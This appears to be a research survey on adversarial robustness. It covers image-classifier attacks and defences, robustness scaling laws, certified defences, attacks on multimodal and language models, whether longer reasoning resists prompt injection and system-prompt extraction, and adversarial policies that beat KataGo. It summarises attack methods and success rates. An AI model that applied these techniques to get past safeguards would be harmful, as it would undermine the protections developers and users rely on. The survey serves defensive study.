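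RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it lists and records any lower robust accuracy that someone obtains with an adaptive attack. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 that classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

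But a fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses, as happened with a much more promising defence from Google DeepMind. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, gave a network each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. The idea came partly from the small movements of the human eye, which give the brain many slightly different views. They also found that when an attack makes a network's final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, the earlier layers still mostly represent a dog. So they combined predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax, which stops any single layer from dominating the result.

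Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% under AutoAttack without any adversarial training, and about 78% with a little. The first figure was comparable to that of the best networks at the time, and the second would have been a clear record. Another encouraging sign was that images altered to raise the network's score for a class looked like that class to a person, which is typical of robust networks.

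Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the released code and measured 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. To test the attack itself, they altered the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one for only 60% of the images. A plot of the loss around an image was full of spikes because the network added new random noise each time it ran. Following the slope at one point therefore helps little in finding an adversarial example.

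Their own attack used only known techniques. A plain projected gradient attack with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. They then computed the attack on a version of the network that used a simple average instead of CrossMax, and when they gave the altered images to the real network, its accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradients over many noisy runs reduced it to 27.5%, and further changes, including more steps and a different loss function, reduced it to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but sampling error cannot explain a fall of 50 points. They attacked the released version, so the result does not directly measure the robustness of the unreleased 78% network, which also had some adversarial training.

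The first version of this re-evaluation was also wrong. Fort found a bug that let the changes accumulate over several stages of the attack until they were ten times the permitted size. To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

Zhang and colleagues write that every defence tested by attack rather than by proof has eventually broken unless it relied on adversarial training. Talluri describes a similar failure for diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans up the input before it is classified. The high scores disappeared once researchers computed the gradients correctly and ran the random steps enough times. Adversarial training is not completely reliable either, because one version of it, TRADES, can also mask gradients under some settings.

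### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows how far the best robust accuracy on RobustBench's list has risen under the 8/255 budget. It includes the best network from each year with a new record.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0.0% | 94.78% | None |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Photographs |
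| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Photographs |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Photographs |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |

The 2018 entry is Mądry and colleagues' network, and the 2024 entry is Bartoldson and colleagues', which still held first place on RobustBench in April 2026. A version of the 2024 network with an added filtering step had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced that to 73.10%.

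The highest AutoAttack figure without such a correction is 74.97%, which Wu, Song and colleagues reached with a vision transformer in the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. All the record-holders in the table are convolutional networks, an older design. RobustBench had not listed the transformer by April 2026, so 73.71% was still the highest figure listed there.

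Much of the improvement came from more data, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory of robust learning would predict. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training one architecture on different mixtures of real and generated CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy under a 40-step attack was 56.85% with real images only and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.16% to 94.40%.

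Progress has slowed. The record rose by 22 points between 2018 and 2020, but by only 8 points in the next four years. Carlini recalls that the trend looked roughly linear when AutoAttack came out, and that extending the line would have given about 90% by the time of his talk. He estimates that more than nine thousand papers have been written on the topic.

Robust accuracy is much lower on harder image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the top network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 44.07%.

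### Would more computation be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to forecast how far adversarial training can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, using generators of different quality. For a perfect generator, their scaling law for $N$ parameters and $D$ training images is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

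where the loss $L$ covers both ordinary and attacked images. Lower-quality images raise $E$, the part that scale cannot remove, and also change $B$.

The law showed that earlier record attempts had used networks that were too large and trained them on too little data. A network less than a third the size of a previous record-holder, using the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. A larger run, using more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, set the 73.71% record.

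The same law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images. Matching the researchers' estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run and about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Such a large extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes that the training method and type of network stay the same. Wu and colleagues' result with transformers is a reason to doubt the assumption about network type. The estimate is still good evidence that scaling up the 2024 method alone will not solve the problem.

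To find out why there might be a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 each classified these images. The people got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also get the other 7,371 attacked images right, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a convincing picture of something else. The benchmark counts any label other than the original as an error, even for these images. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated score for people to 96.46%.

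This explains part of the shortfall, but less than the match between the two 90% figures suggests. The human judges got more than a tenth of these photographs wrong before the attack, so some of their errors come from small, unclear pictures. There were only three judges, all from the research team, which makes them a small and unrepresentative sample. The attacks also targeted the network, not the judges. Even by the study's own count, the network failed on 1,902 images that still showed the right object.

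### What robustness costs

Papers on defences usually report clean accuracy without saying how accurate an undefended network would be. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, first against the best ordinary model, then against an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

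| Test | Below the best ordinary model | Below a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 budget of 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity budget of 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

The second column is the better guide to how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs or far more data. The matching is imperfect, though, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half the models. Leaving those out reduces the CIFAR-100 figure to 14.0.

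These averages include many old defences, and newer ones lose less accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ten most robust networks on that dataset are on average 5.85 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.50%. Wu and colleagues' transformer has a clean accuracy of 95.76%, slightly above the undefended network that RobustBench uses for comparison. Its training included 50 million synthetic images, so the comparison does not show that making a network robust leaves its accuracy unchanged. Still, the transformer shows that a network can be robust on most images and classify ordinary ones very well, which fits Yang and colleagues' argument that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on photographs.

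Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value gets no training on attacks that change a few pixels drastically, rotate the picture slightly or distort its colours. Talluri describes a 2023 study by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most effective attack, the models did worse than random guessing. This result is less serious if people could not recognise the most strongly altered images either. But Talluri also reports a gap of 23.5 points between leading models' average and worst-case robustness to several kinds of attack, so a network's RobustBench score can greatly overstate its resistance to an attacker who can choose among them.

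### Defences with a guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within some distance of a given image can alter the network's answer. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within that distance.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019 in its modern form, can give such a guarantee for almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, often 1,000 or more, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who moves the image by an L2 distance $r$ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. The winning label must keep a share of at least

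$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The label still wins if this share is more than half, so the answer is safe for any change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed distance is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all got the same label, the guarantee would reach only about 0.6 at 99.9% confidence, well short of the 1.7 that the 8/255 budget allows. More noise would extend the guarantee but also make the picture harder to classify.

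Other methods limit how fast a network's scores can change instead of adding random noise. If the winning label leads by 0.4 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the label. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this to a vision transformer. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in its comparison is 87.0% accurate on clean images and 82.3% accurate under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. At most 82.3% of images can have a guarantee at that distance, because any image with one would have survived the attack. This budget is less than a third of the L2 budget on RobustBench.

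Guarantees at the standard L-infinity budget have reduced accuracy far more. A small network from 2020 on the RobustBench list has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly every image that the network still classifies correctly under attack. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. A proof is also only as reliable as the software that checks it, and Talluri cites a test that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

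### Correction or patch?

Researchers disagree about what adversarial training does to a network. Optimists think it slowly corrects what the network has learned, until its classes have roughly the same boundaries as a person's. Sceptics think it only teaches the network to ignore the particular changes that the tests use, without fixing the underlying problem.

The changes needed to fool a robust network are some of the best evidence for the hopeful view. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust digit classifier with a large enough L2 budget, the attack erased part of the loop of a 9 to make a 4 or a 7, and part of an 8 to make a 3. Similarly, some attacked CIFAR-10 images fooled both Bartoldson and colleagues' network and the human judges. Such resemblances are not enough on their own, because attacks on the multi-resolution ensemble also produced meaningful pictures, yet its robust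 accuracy was only 11%. But adversarially trained networks have also kept much of their robustness under attacks published years later, which gradient masking alone would not explain.

The failures against other kinds of attack support the sceptics. A network that recognised horses as people do should still recognise one when the attacker switches from small pixel changes to a slight rotation. Adversarial training also assumes that someone can specify the permitted changes and knows the right answer after each one. For a photograph and a budget of 8/255, the original label is usually still right, although the human study found exceptions. For a system that judges whether a plan is good, a small edit to the plan might reverse the right answer, and nobody has a list of all the edits an attacker might try.

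The evidence best fits a partial correction, in which adversarial training makes networks rely more on things people can see, but mostly only as far as the chosen budget requires. Researchers could test this by attacking the 2018 and 2024 record-holders with rotations, colour shifts and other changes that neither network trained on, at strengths that leave people's answers unchanged. The newer network scores 30 points higher under the standard budget. If most of that advantage carried over to the unfamiliar attacks, the hopeful view would be much stronger. If it vanished, the extra data and computation would have achieved little more than a better score on one test.

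## Do larger and more capable models resist adversarial examples?

Engineers trained the record-holding CIFAR-10 networks specifically to withstand attacks. Most developers aim for capability instead, which has so far brought only some robustness, though it has brought many other abilities. Larger models cope better with crude damage to their inputs, but size alone doesn't reliably protect them from an attacker who searches for the worst change. Some game-playing programs that are far better than any person still lose to opponents that amateurs can beat.

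### Image models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It tested them with six kinds of alteration, including colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, added objects and artistic renditions. For each model it measured the attack success rate, the share of images classified correctly before the alteration that the model got wrong afterwards.

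On average, this rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The paper's summary writes both figures with a percent sign, but its formula shows that they are points and not proportions. For a model with $N$ parameters, the fitted success rate in percent is

$$141.18 - 13.39\log_{10} N.$$

The formula predicts a rate of 42% for ResNet-50, an older network with 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for a model with 1.14 billion. The largest version of DINOv2, a family of models from Meta, is that size but did better than predicted, with a rate of 10.3%, the lowest of the 36 models.

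Larger models usually have larger training sets, so the trend for each partly reflects the other. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of model size stayed nearly as large (12.5 points), but the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points. The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many only came close to matching it. The 36 models also differ in architecture and training method, so the fit can't isolate the effect of size.

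These black-box attacks used no gradients or other information from inside the model, and they changed the pictures visibly. They weren't the worst alterations an attacker could find, so they measure something closer to distribution shift than to robust accuracy. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran gradient attacks on the smallest version of DINOv2. The model classified 94.89% of unaltered photographs correctly, but 0.00% after a change of at most 3/255 per colour value, less than half the standard CIFAR-10 budget. This shows that a good record on visible corruptions may reveal little about how a model handles small, computed changes, though the experiment doesn't test the effect of size.

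Leading commercial models that accept both images and text are much larger, and attackers cannot see their parameters, but they are still vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made changes to images that were too faint for people to notice, and ten such models responded as if they had been shown a different picture chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An earlier attack averaged 44.0% on the same models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered image of a panda that three commercial models all described as a dog. Rates may differ for the newer models released since.

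### Language models of different sizes

The best evidence on size comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models into classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. An attacker could add a short string of tokens to the text without changing the correct answer, since a spam email with ten meaningless tokens at the end is still spam. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion).

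In models not trained against attacks, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. The trend was even less consistent for Qwen2.5.

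*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early account of the same project, reports that chance had a large effect on robustness. Changing the random seed, or starting from a slightly earlier saved copy of the model, could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The paper suggests that training can produce many different models that classify ordinary text equally well, but that only some of them are robust. Size seems to have little effect on which kind training produces.

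Size helped much more when combined with adversarial training. Howe and colleagues found that just five rounds of this training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each training step required more.

Larger models also generalised better to a somewhat different attack. After training on strings at the end of a text, they kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the string 90% of the way through, while smaller models kept less. But no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning, whereas a person who had learned to ignore nonsense at the end of an email would easily ignore it at the start.

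Attackers can also spend more computation. Let $D$ be the computation that a defender spends on adversarial training, and $A$ the amount an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of examples. The measurements roughly follow

$$A = cD^s.$$

If $s$ were 1, doubling the defender's compute would double the compute the attacker needs. Howe and colleagues found that $s$ was below 1 for every model size they studied on the spam task. With $s = 0.8$, a defender who used ten times as much compute would force the attacker to use only about 6.3 times as much. At any fixed model size, the attacker therefore gains an advantage when both sides increase their compute at the same rate.

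But larger models had a higher $c$, so attacking them took more compute after the same amount of defensive training. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters and one type of defence, and the balance of compute was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

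Other studies of model size also report mixed results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion, and one type of attack worked better as size increased. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favourable trend across 21 language models that had to learn a task from examples in a prompt, some of which an attacker had changed. Models with greater capacity tended to tolerate more tampering if they could do the task at all. However, a model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated less than a related one with 590 million.

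In one test of size, Howe and colleagues did find that larger Qwen2.5 chat models were steadily better at refusing harmful requests under attack. These models had already been through safety training, which the researchers think explains the difference. Larger models learn more from each example of an attack, so size makes defensive training more effective but does not replace it.

### Longer reasoning

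Developers can also give a finished model more computation each time it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and longer reasoning usually makes them better at difficult problems. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning also makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust.

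In one experiment, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage written by an attacker. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model had to answer a question from a web page containing hostile instructions. Unlike the image defences described earlier, longer reasoning required no adversarial training or knowledge of the attack.

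Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules, and they generally needed more attempts when the model used more reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning, around 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

Longer reasoning did not always protect the model. When the rules left it unclear which answers were allowed, attackers soon obtained text that an automated grader counted as harmful, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the grader's standards and the model's rules, rather than to a failure of robustness. Attackers who could freely set some of the model's internal inputs, which ordinary users cannot do, succeeded almost every time. The protection also depends on the model using the extra computation, and some attacks reduced how much it used.

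The gains were small for images too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate against a version of o1 fell from 46% to 39% on pictures that researchers had altered to fool an earlier Google model. The team, which includes Bartoldson and Fort from the image-defence work, proposed that reasoning adds robustness only if a model already understands the altered input reasonably well.

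They tested this with three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The versions averaged 1.0%, 20.1% and 61.5% on four standard tests under attack, depending on how much adversarial training they had received. The researchers then told each version to ignore any text in a picture, while an attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat an insulting sentence. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the sentence. For the most robust version, the loss after 300 steps of the attack was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. The instruction made almost no difference to the middle version, and the attack on the least robust version succeeded.

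A larger reasoning model behaved similarly. It gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. Longer reasoning can't produce the right label if the model's representation of the picture no longer contains the evidence. For example, when shown a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model referred to the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, decided it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

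*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on text to 12 openly available models. The table shows approximate results for individual models as the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

| Test | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B ignores an instruction hidden in a document | 35% | 75% |
| QwQ-32B keeps a secret from its own instructions | 60% | 80% |
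| Qwen3-8B refuses a harmful request | 70% | 70% |
| R1-Qwen-14B keeps a hidden instruction out of its reasoning | 90% | under 20% |

The last row matters if the attacker can read the reasoning. Every extra token is another chance to write something that should stay private. If each token carries an independent risk $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token has a one in 10,000 risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. A leak is serious if the attacker wants a secret, but it may be harmless if the attacker wants the model to take some action and the final answer is still correct.

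Results from 2026 don't follow a simple rule either. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that more reasoning made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b safer, with diminishing gains. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models in conversations where the user kept challenging them. Most did significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), longer reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score on unaltered inputs from 20.83% to 31.67%, but altered inputs did more damage as the reasoning grew longer. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning did not reliably protect against their altered images and sometimes made the attack more effective.

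*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) plausibly suggests that reasoning can help because writing out intermediate steps gives a model the chance to reconsider an early misleading signal. This only works if the model can recognise the signal as misleading. That is easy when an instruction breaks an explicit rule, but an altered image may contain nothing to show that it is misleading.

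### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Current language models still have weaknesses in ordinary use, so someone could argue that they will become robust once they are skilled enough. Go programs provide a test of this argument because they surpassed the best human players years ago. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them.

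Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent had access to the moves KataGo's network favoured in any position, but not to the network's parameters. During games, it could only place stones or pass.

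An adversarial program trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the adversarial program. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. The strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

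The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats any human, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so skill at Go can't be a single scale on which the better player usually wins. KataGo's strength had been measured in games between competent players. The dangerous rings hardly ever occur in those games, so serious errors in such positions barely affected its measured strength. The adversary made the rings occur in nearly every game. KataGo's results against competent players and against the adversary differ in the same way as an image classifier's average loss and worst-case loss.

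KataGo was superhuman in the usual sense of skill, yet easy to exploit. It was less skilled than people had thought only if "skill" includes playing well in every possible position, which no record of wins against ordinary opponents can establish.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs were already far better than people, the attacker had few legal moves, and defending against the attack should not conflict with playing well. People who learned about the ring strategy could also explain to beginners how to avoid it.

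KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further until it won again. They also found a different weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not legally recapture. For the next defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The final version beat all the earlier attackers but lost to new ones. Their last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness, but ring attacks beat that version too.

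The table gives the adversaries' win rates against three versions of KataGo. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman when it examines 64 or more.

| Version of KataGo | Continuations examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| With ring positions added to training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
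| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |

Looking further ahead helped, much as longer reasoning helps language models, but the original program remained vulnerable even when it considered ten million continuations. The defences also made attacks harder without preventing them. The adversary that won 81% of games needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

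Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the variations in the same way. KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training games but did not reliably handle new ones, so its lack of robustness is also a failure of generalisation. The transformer failed too, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only copies of itself and has little incentive to explore positions that they all misjudge.

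### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Safety failures in a general-purpose language model are often less clear-cut than a lost game of Go or a spam filter's mistake. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 paper by Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, argues that language models have made the field's problems worse in this way.

They argue first that a successful attack on a language model is hard to define, because it may mean getting a "harmful" answer instead of a wrong label, and even people disagree about which answers are harmful. There is also no natural perturbation budget. A model should withhold dangerous instructions whatever the user writes, so researchers have to consider every possible input.

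Attacks are harder to search for without a budget or a precise goal. Text consists of separate tokens that an attacker cannot adjust by tiny amounts, so gradient methods work less well than on images. Rando and colleagues report that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models. This leaves defenders unable to generate strong attacks for adversarial training. Nobody can prove a guarantee about a property that has no formal definition, either.

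Evaluation is also less reliable. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the model under test. A defence that blocks every answer the judge labels harmful will get a perfect safety score, even if the judge misses half of all harmful answers. A model that refuses everything would also look safe, so researchers have to measure usefulness as well, which is hard for a system with so many uses. Companies also change their models without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an experiment.

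Rando and colleagues consider four alternative views. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that this may explain part of the difference, but defending against small changes to images was meant to be an easier first step, and it is still unsolved. Another view is that language models pose a simpler problem, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must know when each label is right. They answer that the same dangerous information can take many forms, so it is hard even to define what the model must never write.

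Others think that combining several imperfect safeguards could make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but warn that complicated and secret defences are hard for outsiders to test. Some also argue that the field is already making progress because each new generation of models is harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement in the worst case, where attackers can still defeat the safeguards of deployed models.

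The reasoning experiments support the emphasis on definitions, since longer reasoning helped most where the rules were explicit and success was easy to check, and least where the rules were ambiguous. But a clear definition is not enough to make a problem easy: all three defences failed in Go, which has exact rules and an undisputed result. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand adversarial attacks work on small, formal problems like this, where they can at least tell whether a defence has worked.

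## Why would solving these problems be a sign of fundamental progress?

Few people need a Go program that never loses to an amateur's trick. Researchers care about such failures partly because they suspect that a proper fix would reveal something missing from machine learning as a whole. The argument covers generalisation as well as adversarial examples, and it runs as follows:

- Both problems have persisted as models have grown.
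- People generalise well and are hard to fool, so a solution is possible.
- Since more scale has not produced one, researchers must be missing a principle of learning.
- A principle that basic would improve learning in general.

### Sutskever's comparison with people

Ilya Sutskever, who co-discovered adversarial examples, made the argument for generalisation in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". It puzzled him that models did so well on hard tests but made strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

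Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, because companies train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. When Patel asked what the second student had before those 100 hours, Sutskever called it the "it" factor, so the analogy doesn't explain why the students differ.

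People may see and move well because their ancestors needed to for hundreds of millions of years, and this helps a teenager learn to drive in ten hours. But mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Sutskever's more substantial argument is that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, they probably have a better general method of learning rather than a large stock of inherited knowledge.

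This rules out an inherited knowledge of algebra, but people may still inherit abilities used in mathematics, such as a sense of space or a capacity for language. Sutskever also said he has ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely. His company, SSI, is relying on those ideas, and outsiders cannot judge them yet.

### Have the problems resisted scale?

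Scale has helped with adversarial examples but has not solved them. An early OpenAI post described them as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term. Networks have grown enormously since then, and larger models do gain more from adversarial training, but the scaling law for this training on CIFAR-10 still levels off near 90% robustness even with unlimited computation.

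The record on generalisation is more mixed. Since Sutskever's interview, the best models have learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people take. His complaint now applies more to the training of a model's weights than to what a model can learn within a session.

Language models are also still trained on far more language than people take in. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens receives 500,000 times as much.

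Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, so perhaps a large enough model could close the gap. Patel tests this with the standard scaling law for language models. Like the law for adversarial training, it adds a parameter term, $A/N^\alpha$, and a data term, $B/D^\beta$, to a loss that scale cannot remove. Here $D$ is the number of training tokens.

In DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, $\alpha$ was 0.34 and $\beta$ was 0.28. A developer who gets the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation chooses $N$ and $D$ so that $\alpha A/N^\alpha = \beta B/D^\beta$. The parameter term is then 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no parameter term at all, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total loss. That would cut the data requirement by a factor of

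$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5.$$

A saving of less than tenfold is tiny compared with a gap of many thousandfold, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation is good evidence that size alone will not make this training method as efficient as a person. It is weaker evidence about other methods, because the formula describes average loss on text under one training method, and nobody has checked it anywhere near infinite size. The calculation also does not measure how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new skill.

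### Do people show that a solution exists?

Sutskever treats human learning as proof that better generalisation is possible. The usual objection is that the comparison is unfair because it ignores evolution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this objection in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that a language model starts from random weights, whereas a brain starts with regions already connected to its senses and muscles. He places a model's training somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

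Patel answers that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its three billion letters take up less than one gigabyte at two bits each. The largest models take up terabytes. Evolution could have found good learning rules and goals, but each brain must still learn most of its connections from experience. If that is right, whatever gives people their advantage has a short description, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to discover it.

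He also considers the objection that people learn from sight and touch as well as words. Counting that data would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf miss much of it and are just as intelligent. Evolution also can't easily explain why models need so many examples for each additional skill after their basic training, when an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

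Sutskever himself raised a different doubt, that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, people might learn efficiently partly because of their brains' computing power, and matching them could require much better hardware. Human learning would still prove that a solution exists, but not that it will be practical soon.

People are weaker evidence that the problem of adversarial examples can be solved than that the problem of generalisation can. They resist input changes computed on artificial networks, but nobody has been able to use a brain's own gradients to design an attack on it.

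### Does a solution need a new principle?

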